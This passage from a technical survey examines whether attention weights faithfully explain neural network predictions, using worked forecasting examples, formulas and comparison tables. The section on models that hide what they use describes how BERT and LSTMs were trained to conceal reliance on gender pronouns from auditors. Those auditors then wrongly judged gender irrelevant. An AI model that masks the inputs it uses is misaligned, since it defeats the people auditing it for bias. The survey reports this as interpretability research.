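One test of premise 2 used a scathing film review, which the model scored at 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. The model put much of its attention on the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasized "was" instead and gave the same score. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of 0.006.

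They searched for such adversarial weights systematically. For each text, they looked for weights as far as possible from the original ones that moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the distance between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\alpha') = \tfrac12\sum_t \alpha_t\ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \tfrac12\sum_t \alpha'_t\ln\frac{\alpha'_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \tfrac12(\alpha_t+\alpha'_t),$$

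which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights with no overlap. In many texts the search came close to 0.69. The main exception was discharge summaries that the model had classed as diabetic. There, a few telling words seem to decide the matter, and moving attention off them did change the prediction.

The earlier toy calculation shows why such weights are easy to find. Three past hours had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and values of 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0, giving an output of 0.47. Weights of 0, 0.49 and 0.51 give the same output, even though the first hour's share of the attention falls from two thirds to zero. The divergence between the two sets of weights is about 0.34, half the maximum.

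The freedom to vary the weights grows quickly with more inputs. A film review in these experiments has 179 words on average. The weights must sum to one and keep a single output fixed, so they can vary in 177 directions. A forecaster that used one set of weights over 168 hours for 24 outputs, with a linear output layer, would leave at least 143.

Wiegreffe and Pinter use this freedom to argue against premise 2. They write that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention offers one explanation, and another that fits equally well doesn't make it false. The premise seems too strong as a condition for faithfulness. A calculator that adds 2 and 3 gets the same answer as one that adds 1 and 4, but the first one still added 2 and 3. The adversarial weights do show that an attention map alone doesn't determine the prediction. The reader also needs the numbers $\theta\cdot h_t$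 to see why the score is 0.01.

Jain and Wallace partly anticipated the objection. They accept that several plausible explanations may exist, but think a model should then highlight all of them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection is to how Jain and Wallace produced the alternative weights. The attention layer learned its weights together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace removed it and inserted weights that no trained layer had produced, doing so separately for each text. The experiment doesn't show that one model could produce all these alternative weights while still predicting well. Ju and colleagues, whom Bibal and colleagues cite, go further and say the altered network no longer counts as a trained model.

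That last claim is too broad, because it would also rule out deletion tests, which put the network in a state it would not reach by itself. Experimenters often alter one part of a system to find out what depends on it. But Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that an auditor will only see attention maps that a trained model produces, so it matters whether training can produce misleading ones.

### Four tests of trained attention

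They proposed four tests for deciding when attention might serve as an explanation, and tried them on the same LSTM design.

The first test replaces the learned weights with uniform ones and retrains the model. On two news datasets, the F1 score (where 1 is perfect) hardly fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Learned weights can't explain much in a model that does almost as well without them, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets. The fall was larger for diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706, and for anaemia, from 0.938 to 0.899. Some of the most striking evidence against attention as an explanation, including the $\tau$ of 0.13 on newsgroup posts, therefore came from tasks where learning the weights barely improved the score.

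For the second test, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention maps vary without adversarial training. The maps varied little on the short film reviews but a lot on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial maps for those summaries less surprising.

The third test moves the attention weights into a simpler network that scores each word without seeing its neighbours, and keeps those weights frozen while the rest of the network trains. The table shows the simpler network's F1 scores with attention weights from four sources.

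| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarially trained LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights worked better than those the simple network learned itself, so they are not arbitrary and pick out words that are useful for the task. The test can't show whether the LSTM used those words in the same way, because it measures how the simple network performs.

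The last row comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new model to copy the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights far from the original's. This answers their own objection, since one set of parameters now has to produce unusual attention weights for every text. On all four datasets, the new models could reach an average divergence of at least 0.4 with F1 level with the original. At higher divergences the results varied by task. The diabetes model's F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, while the model for long reviews still scored 0.905 at 0.615.

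On the long reviews, the adversarial model's weights did worse than uniform ones in the simple network (0.700 against 0.863), so they stress unhelpful words. Yet the LSTM that produced them classified the reviews as well as before, presumably because it had already encoded the classification in the hidden states at those positions. Wiegreffe and Pinter rightly treat the poor result in the simple network as evidence in favour of ordinary attention. It also shows that a fully trained, accurate model can produce an attention map from which a reader learns very little.

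Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, repeated the adversarial training and found the results hard to interpret. A model trained to copy the original's predictions also copies its mistakes, which pushes it towards similar patterns in the data. Without knowing which words matter, nobody can tell whether an attention map far from the original's is misleading or another good explanation.

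All of these adversaries required a special training objective. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey and Vashisht (2022) studied classification tasks where only one segment of the input determines the answer. They found that even without such an objective, training can produce accurate models whose attention fails to identify that segment.

### How many weights must go before the decision changes

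In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights identify the hidden states that matter to the layers above, a weaker requirement than identifying important words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their models sorted questions into ten topics or predicted a review's rating.

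Tests that remove a single attention weight give some support to attention as an explanation. In a model that assigns weights to whole sentences in Yahoo questions, removing the highest weight changed the decision in 8.7% of cases when removing a random one did not. In 1.3% of cases, only removing the random weight changed the decision. In 89.6%, neither removal did, although the questions average only about six sentences. This may be because several sentences in a question about sport, for example, are each enough to identify the topic.

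They then removed states one at a time, in the order set by different rankings, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight did better. In every model with an encoder before the attention layer, the texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Often the decision changed only after a large fraction of the states had been removed, even where attention covered hundreds of words and most of the weights were tiny.

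The gradient may help because it supplies the factor that an attention map leaves out. In the formula for $\hat{y}$, the gradient of the score with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $\theta\cdot h_t$, and multiplying it by $\alpha_t$ gives the position's contribution to the score, $\alpha_t(\theta\cdot h_t)$. Serrano and Smith also tried ranking by weight times gradient, which was often slightly faster than ranking by the gradient alone. Liu and colleagues' finding that the same multiplication removes most wrong signs also fits this explanation.

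The encoder also affected these results. When Serrano and Smith replaced the LSTM-like encoder with one that mixes only neighbouring words, decisions changed after far fewer removals. With no encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. This claim is milder than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper and probably better supported by the evidence.

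### Models that hide what they use

An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model uses gender might check how much attention it gives to "she" and "Mr". Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that this check can fail completely. They trained models to keep attention away from selected words that were needed for the task, and measured the models' accuracy.

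In one task the label depended only on the pronouns in a biography. BERT, a widely used text Transformer, reached 100% accuracy with the pronouns and 72.8% without them. In the ordinary model, the head that attended most to the pronouns gave them 99.7% of its weight. After the special training, no head gave them more than 0.001%, yet accuracy was still 99.9%. The model must still have been using the pronouns, since it could not have scored so well without them.

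The trick did not always work. When the task was to judge a film review with an unrelated sentence attached, an LSTM's accuracy fell by 16 points as its attention moved off the review, while BERT's hardly fell.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways a model can use a word while giving it little attention. An LSTM can copy the word's information into neighbouring positions before the attention layer. When they set the weights on pronouns to zero, the LSTM still classified over 99% of biographies correctly. A model without an encoder can't copy information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. Before that, it had compensated for the pronouns' tiny weights by making their vectors much larger.

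They also showed three graduate students attention maps from LSTMs that used gender to tell surgeons from other physicians. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original maps and 0% when they saw the manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated maps almost as trustworthy as the originals (2.67 against 3.00 out of 4). The sample was small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

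These models learned their misleading weights in training, so the objection to weights inserted afterwards doesn't apply. But they were built deliberately, so they provide little evidence of how often an ordinary model's weights fail to show what it uses. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) suggests that attention can help to diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong part of the data. A large weight on a faulty meter reading is a good reason to investigate, although these models show that a small weight wouldn't prove the reading had no effect.

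### Why not use a saliency method?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the debate had overlooked why researchers would use attention weights instead of saliency methods. The goal in most of the papers was to find which inputs mattered most to a prediction, and the intended user seemed to be a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Saliency methods are designed for that goal. They score inputs by gradients, by passing relevance backwards through the network or by deleting inputs, and they usually follow the computation from input to output. Attention weights describe one point along the way, where the vectors may already mix information from many inputs.

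They add that researchers often judge attention by comparing it with gradients, when those researchers could use the gradients instead. Convenience doesn't justify using attention either, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They also cite work in which saliency methods matched words better than attention did even in machine translation, where attention first seemed to show which words correspond.

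Bibal and colleagues offer two replies. The first is that the network has learned its attention weights anyway, so it would be useful if they could also serve as explanations. The second is that the debate has led to methods for making attention more faithful. The first reply is a hope, and the second is a better reason to value the debate than to trust the weights.

A better reply is that attention weights are the exact values used in a real step of the computation. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that they give partial transparency because they show how the network weighted its hidden states. Unlike many saliency scores, they need no baseline input and no replacement value for a deleted hour. Bastings and Filippova themselves concede that a list of saliency scores reveals little about how inputs interact.

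The reply works for a developer who wants to know what a particular head does. Bastings and Filippova accept that use and call the role of attention a perfectly good research subject. They object to using attention weights to explain a model's output, and the reply doesn't answer that objection. A grid operator who asks which hours raised tomorrow's forecast is asking about the whole computation, so their objection seems right in that case.

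### Disagreements about facts and about a word

Much of the dispute disappears once the participants define "explanation", as Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge. If an explanation only has to be plausible, not faithful, a rival account does not undermine it and premise 2 fails. If it has to show how inputs lead to outputs, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the premise makes sense and that adversarial weights are evidence against attention as an explanation. According to Bibal and colleagues, Jacovi and Goldberg also attribute the dispute to different assumptions about how to evaluate an explanation.

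Whether attention weights can be causal explanations also depends partly on the definition of causation. According to Bibal and colleagues, Grimsley and colleagues hold that attention weights alone can't be causal explanations, because nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model. That seems too strong for software, since Serrano and Smith changed the weights while leaving every hidden state as it was. But such an intervention shows the effect of the weights on the output, not the effect of the original words.

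Other disagreements are about facts, and experiments can settle them:

- **Whether the task matters.** Vashishth and colleagues found that random weights barely hurt the classification of single texts, while changing the weights does serious damage in translation and in tasks that compare two texts. Pruthi and colleagues' figures for English-to-German translation agree: the quality score was 24.4 with learned attention and 18.5 with uniform weights.
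- **Whether sparse attention is more faithful.** Pandey and Vashisht found that methods encouraging sparse weights made attention more interpretable in their tasks. Meister and colleagues, whom Bibal and colleagues cite, found that sparsity generally weakened the correlation with other attribution methods. The two used different standards, so both could be right.
- **Whether better training can repair attention.** Tutek and Šnajder kept each hidden state close to its own word and report more faithful weights. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, multiplied each weight by a learned score for the word itself, and report more faithful explanations than gradient and deletion methods gave.

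In Chrysostomou and Aletras's tests, the repair did not make raw attention weights a better guide to the most important word. Removing the most-attended word changed 8.4% of decisions with one kind of attention and 5.4% with another, and these figures fell to 7.3% and 4.3% with the simplest of their three learned scores. The repair did help when they ranked words by gradient, or by weight times gradient, where the figures rose from 11.7% to 14.0% and from 8.2% to 11.8%.

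Reviewers have not settled the dispute either. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) still describe it as a debate in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a survey since extended to include papers from 2025.

### From recurrent classifiers to Transformers

Jain and Wallace's main results, all four of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests and Tutek and Šnajder's repair are based on recurrent text classifiers with one attention layer. Serrano and Smith also tried other encoders, but not self-attention, which Transformers use. The correlations and removal counts may not carry over to Transformers, because a Transformer has many heads and layers, and changing the attention weights in an early layer changes the queries, keys and values in every later one.

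The arithmetic also applies to Transformers, because in any attention layer a contribution is a weight times a value vector, and many sets of weights can produce the same average. Transformers also mix information before attention, since every layer after the first attends to vectors that earlier layers have mixed. Tracing contributions through several layers is a separate mathematical problem. Pruthi and colleagues' experiment with BERT is direct evidence that a Transformer can rely on a word while giving it almost no attention weight.

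Some forecasting models resemble the disputed text models more than their names suggest. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, for example, has an LSTM before its single attention layer, the same arrangement that made attention hard to interpret in text. Unlike the news classifiers, though, it performs clearly worse with fixed attention weights, so its learned attention at least contributes to its accuracy.

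### Large language models

Recent work on language models has changed how researchers study the question more than what they conclude. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses, which researchers test by disabling parts of the network and observing the effect. Under that approach, a researcher who sees a head attend to last Tuesday would switch the head off before concluding that last Tuesday influenced the forecast.

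Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, altered the attention weights themselves in small language models, including GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two versions of LLaMA-3.2. They started from the idea that function words and punctuation help a model retain earlier context, and added a constant to those tokens' attention scores throughout the network. The largest constant raised the attention these tokens received by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA model. They may have worsened in the larger LLaMA model, though it had only two runs, and the effects in OPT roughly cancelled out.

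Yet the tokens do seem to matter, since inserting commas at clause boundaries helped the models predict words 40 to 80 tokens away. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through what the network computes at their positions, not through the amount of attention they receive. Their conclusion separates weight from content, as the older work on classifiers does, but for models that generate text.

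The experiment is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions away, but the distances at which they found no benefit were 40 to 90. The rise was also modest, given that adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4. And a model can depend heavily on its attention weights yet gain nothing from an increase in a whole class of them, since training has presumably already set them near a useful level. The experiment also did not test whether the weights explain a particular prediction.

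## From attention weights to contributions in a multi-layer Transformer

In a very small Transformer, the forecast divides exactly into one contribution per past step. Larger networks have components that make this division harder to calculate and interpret, and researchers have proposed several ways to approximate it.

### One attention layer

Suppose a forecaster has one attention head, one query and a linear output, with no residual connection or feed-forward layer. The output multiplies the head's weighted average of value vectors $v_j$ by coefficients $w$ and adds a constant $b$, so the forecast is

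$$\hat y = b + w\cdot\sum_j \alpha_j v_j = b + \sum_j \alpha_j u_j, \qquad u_j = w\cdot v_j .$$

The projected value $u_j$ is what step $j$ would add to the forecast if it received all the attention. It depends on the reading and on the reading's position in the window. The contribution of step $j$ is its attention weight times $u_j$.

For example, suppose three past hours have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and projected values of 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0 kWh, and the constant is zero. Their contributions are 0.06, 0.60 and −0.10 kWh, which add up to a forecast of 0.56 kWh. The first hour has the largest weight but the smallest contribution in absolute value.

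A forecaster with 24 linear outputs has a different $w$ for each, so a single set of attention weights gives 24 different lists of contributions.

### Why a contribution is not an effect

The contributions add up exactly, but they don't tell us what the forecast would have been without a given hour. If we remove the first hour, the softmax shares its 60% between the other two, whose weights become 0.75 and 0.25. The forecast then rises from 0.56 to 1.25. In general, removing step $j$ and leaving the other scores alone gives

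$$\hat y - \hat y_{\text{without } j} = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(u_j - \bar u), \qquad \bar u = \sum_k \alpha_k u_k .$$

| Past hour | Weight | Projected value | Contribution | Forecast minus forecast without this hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | −0.69 |
| Second | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Third | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 | −0.17 |

The most attended hour contributes least to the sum, but removing it has the largest effect, because its 60% of the attention would then go mostly to the second hour. Both measures are correct, but a grid operator who asks what would have happened without a reading needs the last column.

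Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the effect of small changes in a slightly larger model, a text classifier with one attention layer, several heads and a linear output. For one head and a fixed query $q$, the gradient with respect to token vector $x_t$ is

$$\nabla_{x_t}\hat y = \alpha_t\left[\,W_V w + \frac{u_t-\bar u}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_K q\,\right].$$

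The first term comes from the change in the token's projected value. The second comes from the change in its attention weight and contains the same factor, $u_t - \bar u$, as the removal formula. The two terms can have opposite signs. If a higher reading in the first hour raises that hour's projected value from 0.1 to 0.2 but also raises its attention score by 0.3, the forecast falls from 0.56 to 0.55.

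They also analysed LIME, which replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts whose words are all different, they showed that LIME's score for a word is close to

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t u_t - \alpha^0_t u^0_t\right),$$

where $\alpha^0_t$ and $u^0_t$ are the weight and projected value the placeholder would have at that position if the whole text consisted of placeholders. LIME therefore compares a contribution with the contribution of whatever replaces it. If the second hour contributes 0.60 and its replacement would contribute 0.50, the formula gives a score of only 0.15.

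Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insights than attention weights, because both take account of the value vectors and the output layer. That seems right for this model, though the formulas show only how the methods differ, not which of them is faithful. A token whose projected value is zero still takes attention away from the other tokens. If the first hour's projected value were zero, removing that hour would raise the forecast from 0.50 to 1.25. Lopardo and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that such a token's attention weight does not affect LIME's explanation, and count this as an advantage because the model has cancelled the token's influence. Their own gradient formula includes the token's effect on the attention given to others.

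### Value size, heads and residual paths

In a real network the value vectors have many entries, and a researcher may not want to single out one output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector,

$$\lVert \alpha_j f(x_j)\rVert, \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O ,$$

where $W_O$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to the head. They ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The length of $f(x)$ typically varied by about 22% around its mean for the head, and in one head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

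The difference matters most for tokens with little content. BERT gives large attention weights to commas, full stops and the separator token that marks the end of a paragraph. For separators, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to fall on short vectors and these tokens added little to the output. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Kobayashi and colleagues think BERT attends to separators when the other tokens hold nothing useful for a head, since the weights must sum to one. Attention weights in forecasting Transformers must also sum to one, so a large weight could fall on an hour that adds almost nothing to the head's output.

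However, length is never negative, and a long vector may have no effect on the forecast if it is perpendicular to $w$. In tests by Liu and colleagues on two models that answer questions about images, weight times length had the wrong sign about 40% of the time, no better than raw attention.

With several heads, each step has one contribution per head, and these need to be added up:

$$\hat y = b + \sum_h\sum_j \alpha^{(h)}_j u^{(h)}_j .$$

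Averaging the attention weights across heads or taking the largest weight leaves out the projected values. In a sentiment classifier example from Lopardo and colleagues, both methods ranked "popular" as the most important word, while the gradient methods and LIME did not.

A residual connection adds another term, $w\cdot x_q$, for the token that supplies the query. If that term were 4 kWh in the three-hour example, the forecast would be 4.56 kWh and the attention contributions would account for about an eighth of it.

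### Several layers

A second attention layer works on vectors that the first has already mixed. If we hold the attention weights fixed and ignore feed-forward layers, the part of step $j$ that reaches query $q$ through both attention layers is

$$\sum_k \alpha^{(2)}_{qk}\,\alpha^{(1)}_{kj}\; x_j M^{(1)} M^{(2)} w ,$$

where each $M$ combines a layer's value and output matrices. There are other routes too, since information can skip either layer through the residual connection. An encoder with six layers of eight heads offers nine choices per layer (eight heads or the residual path), or 531,441 combinations, before counting the tokens along the way. The feed-forward layers are nonlinear, so their output has no unique division among the inputs.

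Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to measure how much BERT mixes information from different tokens. They found strong mixing. A token's own share of the vector at its position fell steadily with depth, but it usually remained the largest single share, and most of the rest came from nearby tokens. If forecasting Transformers behave similarly, an attention weight on Tuesday at 6 p.m. in a later layer would still indicate roughly the right part of the week, but not a specific hour.

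*Chain-of-Influence* (Li and Padman, 2025) predicts kidney failure and deaths in intensive care from series of clinical measurements. To trace how one measurement influences a later one, it averages the attention weights over all layers and heads and multiplies the result by importance scores for the two measurements. The average leaves out the value vectors and treats a weight in the last layer as a link between two original time steps. Li and Padman report that deletion tests support their attributions, but these tests can show that the highlighted measurements matter without showing that influence travelled along the paths drawn.

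### Different weights with the same output

Attention weights have another weakness when the number of tokens is large. Brunner and colleagues asked whether the output of a head determines its weights. Let $n$ be the number of tokens and $d_v$ the number of entries in a value vector. A change $\delta$ to one row of weights leaves the head's output exactly as it was if

$$\delta V = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j \delta_j = 0 .$$

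These are $d_v + 1$ equations in $n$ unknowns, so the weights can still change in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. Therefore, when $n$ is greater than $d_v + 1$, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. This result is stronger than Jain and Wallace's because the head's entire output is identical, whereas their adversarial weights kept only the final prediction nearly the same.

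PatchTST is likely to meet the condition. A 336-hour window gives 42 tokens, and splitting the 128 numbers per token equally among four or more heads leaves at most 32 per head. With 16 heads, each head would have 8 numbers, leaving at least 33 free directions. The one-week window, with 21 tokens, would leave 12. An iTransformer with three variables has only three tokens, so its weights would normally be unique.

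As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which is the attention weights minus the part that $V$ maps to zero. In BERT, whose heads are 64-dimensional, effective and raw attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and differ more as texts get longer. Effective attention also lacks raw attention's peak on separator tokens in the middle layers, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements of vector lengths.

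Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) treats this as a defect and proposes a different projection that keeps the weights a probability distribution. Brunner and colleagues suggest that the signs may be informative, but the three-hour example gives a reason for caution. If the projected values in that example are the head's only values, the effective weights are 0.01, 0.22 and −0.11. Multiplying them by the projected values still gives a total of 0.56, but it changes the third hour's contribution from the −0.10 that the network used to +0.11.

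In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that the proof doesn't account for how a head produces its weights. The scores come from multiplying queries by keys, so the score matrix has rank at most $d_k$, the length of a key vector. Many of the alternative weights would need a score matrix of higher rank, which the head can't produce. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues claimed, though still often not unique. Their objection doesn't apply to a head with a single query, because one row of scores has rank at most one whatever its entries are. They also propose giving each head value vectors as long as the token vectors and adding the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them, and report that this doesn't hurt accuracy on ten text datasets.

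Two different attention maps may produce the same forecast. The network still used one particular set of attention weights, which its owner can inspect.

Training can also produce very different attention patterns for the same task. Lopardo and colleagues describe work by Wen and colleagues in which Transformers learning a language of correctly nested brackets reached vastly different solutions under standard training. A single layer's attention pattern could be nearly random while the network remained highly accurate. The rest of the network had adapted to the pattern, so this result doesn't depend on having more tokens than head dimensions. Wen and colleagues warn against interpreting a model from individual components. Lopardo and colleagues also cite a study by Cui and colleagues of a counting task with two distinct solutions, one in which attention barely depends on the tokens and one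 in which it varies with them. Both tasks are artificial, and neither result shows how often forecasting models learn uninformative attention. But they do show that a model's correct outputs are not evidence that its attention map reveals how it produced them.

### Repairing the weights with gradients

Several algorithms try to turn attention weights into better attributions. The table applies some of them to the three-hour example.

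| Method | First hour | Second hour | Third hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Weight times length | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Rollout | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.06 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Integrated gradients on attention | 0.06 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

Gradient-weighted attention, $\alpha_j\,\partial \hat y/\partial \alpha_j$, multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. Serrano and Smith used this product for ranking. With one layer and a linear output, it gives the exact contributions. In a deeper network, the gradient also includes the effect of all later layers.

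Liu and colleagues tested the gradient's sign and size separately to see why the method so rarely gets the sign of an effect wrong. On three datasets, keeping only the gradient's sign left 16% to 27% of cases wrong, and keeping only its size left 7% to 25%. Both were better than raw attention but worse than the full gradient. Size alone can't show a negative effect, but it helps by changing which token ranks highest. For almost every method, wrong signs were more common in text classifiers with more layers, which is a concern for deep forecasters.

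A slope describes only small changes. If the output has levelled off, the slope is near zero even where the attention was essential. Hao and colleagues, whose method Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026), in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection*, describe and revise, therefore apply integrated gradients to the attention matrix $A$ of one head. They scale the matrix up from zero and average the slope along the way:

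$$\mathrm{Attr}(A) = A \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(sA)}{\partial A}\,ds ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $F$ is the model's output. The scores add up to $F(A) - F(0)$. Hao and colleagues found that they were a better guide than raw weights to which heads a network can do without.

Both methods treat the attention weights as if they could change independently of the readings. They therefore leave out how the readings set the weights, which is why removing the first hour had such a large effect. They also attribute the forecast to the weights on tokens in a particular layer, not to the original inputs, so the problem of mixed tokens remains.

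### Rollout and relevance propagation

Attention rollout follows information through all the layers. It assumes that half of each token's new vector comes from its old one and half from attention, and multiplies the resulting matrices:

$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 A^{(l)}, \qquad \tilde A = \hat A^{(L)}\cdots \hat A^{(1)} .$$

Each entry of $\tilde A$ sums over all paths from an input token to a final token. In the one-layer example, rollout halves the attention weights and gives the other half to the token that supplies the query, so the first hour still ranks first. Rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, produces no negative scores, and fixes the residual share at one half regardless of what the network computes.

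A related method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from each input to the outputs. According to Lopardo and colleagues, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that attention flows are Shapley values, at least within a layer, and that raw attention weights are not. This result doesn't make attention flow a fair division of the forecast, because the flow depends only on the attention weights.

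Chen and Nordling (2026), in *Explaining RhythmFormer*, raise another objection to rollout and attention flow. RhythmFormer is a Transformer that estimates a person's pulse from video of their face. Each of its attention layers keeps only the 40 highest-scoring regions, between 6% and 13% of the candidates, and sets the other weights to zero. Rollout and attention flow restored almost all the connections that the individual layers had removed, which Chen and Nordling call leakage.

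Attention rollout multiplies attention weights across layers, so it can score a route between two time steps that no layer connects directly. If Wednesday's token attends to Tuesday's in the second layer, and Tuesday's attended to Monday's in the first, information from Monday can reach Wednesday. With attention weights of 0.4 and 0.6, rollout halves each weight to account for the residual connection and gives this route a score of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. However, it would give the same score if the value vectors along the route were close to zero, in which case little information would pass.

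Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. It starts with the forecast as the total relevance and passes it down, dividing the relevance of each unit among its inputs in proportion to what they supplied:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j ,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ added to unit $j$. Attention doesn't fit this rule directly, because each term is a product of a weight and a value and both depend on the input. AttnLRP, a version that Achtibat and colleagues designed for Transformers, gives half of each term's relevance to the weight and half to the value. In the example, the values and the weights would each receive 0.03, 0.30 and −0.05. A further rule passes the weights' share back through the softmax to the attention scores $s_j$:

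$$R(s_j) = s_j\Big(R(\alpha_j) - \alpha_j\sum_k R(\alpha_k)\Big).$$

The bracketed term is −0.14, 0.22 and −0.08 for the three hours. It equals half of $\alpha_j(u_j - \bar u)$, so AttnLRP, unlike gradient-weighted attention, accounts for the attention that one hour takes from the others.

The equal split is a convention, however, because passing all the relevance to the values would also preserve the total, and would return the plain contributions. Liu and colleagues' tests predate AttnLRP but included two older variants of LRP. Both sometimes gave the top token the wrong sign, as did every other method they tested.

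### A reliability test on pulse estimates

Chen and Nordling (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography*, ran one of the more careful tests of these methods on RhythmFormer. They trained eight models on recordings of people sitting still, speaking, turning their heads or cycling, some in different light. They compared raw attention, rollout and attention flow with Beyond Intuition, which scales rollout by how much the value projection stretches or shrinks each token, then multiplies the result by a mask made from integrated gradients on the last layer's attention.

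To measure faithfulness, they divided each face into eight groups of regions, ranked by attribution score. They replaced each group with the clip's average colour and measured how far the predicted pulse wave moved. The resulting coefficient is 1 if higher-scored groups always have larger effects and −1 if the order is reversed. The table gives some of the medians, including those for a public dataset from their earlier study.

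| Recording | Raw attention | Rollout | Attention flow | Beyond Intuition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | 0.845 | 0.850 | 0.845 | 0.917 |
| Sitting still, 200 lux | 0.701 | 0.703 | 0.641 | 0.837 |
| Sitting still, 40 lux | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.202 | −0.178 |
| Cycling, 200 lux | 0.830 | 0.821 | 0.665 | 0.822 |
| Cycling, 40 lux | 0.537 | 0.521 | 0.345 | 0.201 |

Rollout scored almost the same as raw attention everywhere, so multiplying the layers together did not visibly improve faithfulness. Beyond Intuition was the best method in four of the nine conditions but failed badly for people sitting in dim light, where 117 of 200 clips had a negative coefficient. Chen and Nordling suggest that the model doesn't concentrate on the skin in dim light. That may be true, but raw attention still ranked the regions well in the same recordings, so at least part of the failure seems to come from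 the method itself.

Faithfulness also had little to do with accuracy. Cycling at 200 lux raised the average error from about 2 to 16 beats per minute, yet the attributions were about as faithful as before. Chen and Nordling calculated 252 correlations within individual participants, most of them between an attribution measure and a performance measure. Only 28 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 13. We would expect this from the definition of faithfulness, since a faithful attribution can describe a bad estimate, and so a convincing faithfulness score is no reason to trust a forecast.

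The study's relevance to forecasting is limited. Each model was trained once, all of them share one architecture, and Beyond Intuition used a finer grid than the other methods. The methods collapse the time axis, so the maps show which parts of the face mattered but not which moments. The two studies also print the gradient mask with opposite signs. The earlier formula keeps attention entries whose increase would raise the model's loss, and the later one keeps those whose increase would lower it. If the code followed the formulas, Beyond Intuition's results on the public dataset and on the new recordings come from different masks.

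### What counts as no attention

Integrated gradients on attention measure contributions relative to the output at zero attention, $F(0)$. In October 2026, Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that this reference is not neutral in a standard Transformer. When the method scales one head to zero, the other heads stay active and the residual connection carries the input past the attention layer. The reference output may therefore be close to the final prediction, and it differs between heads and between inputs.

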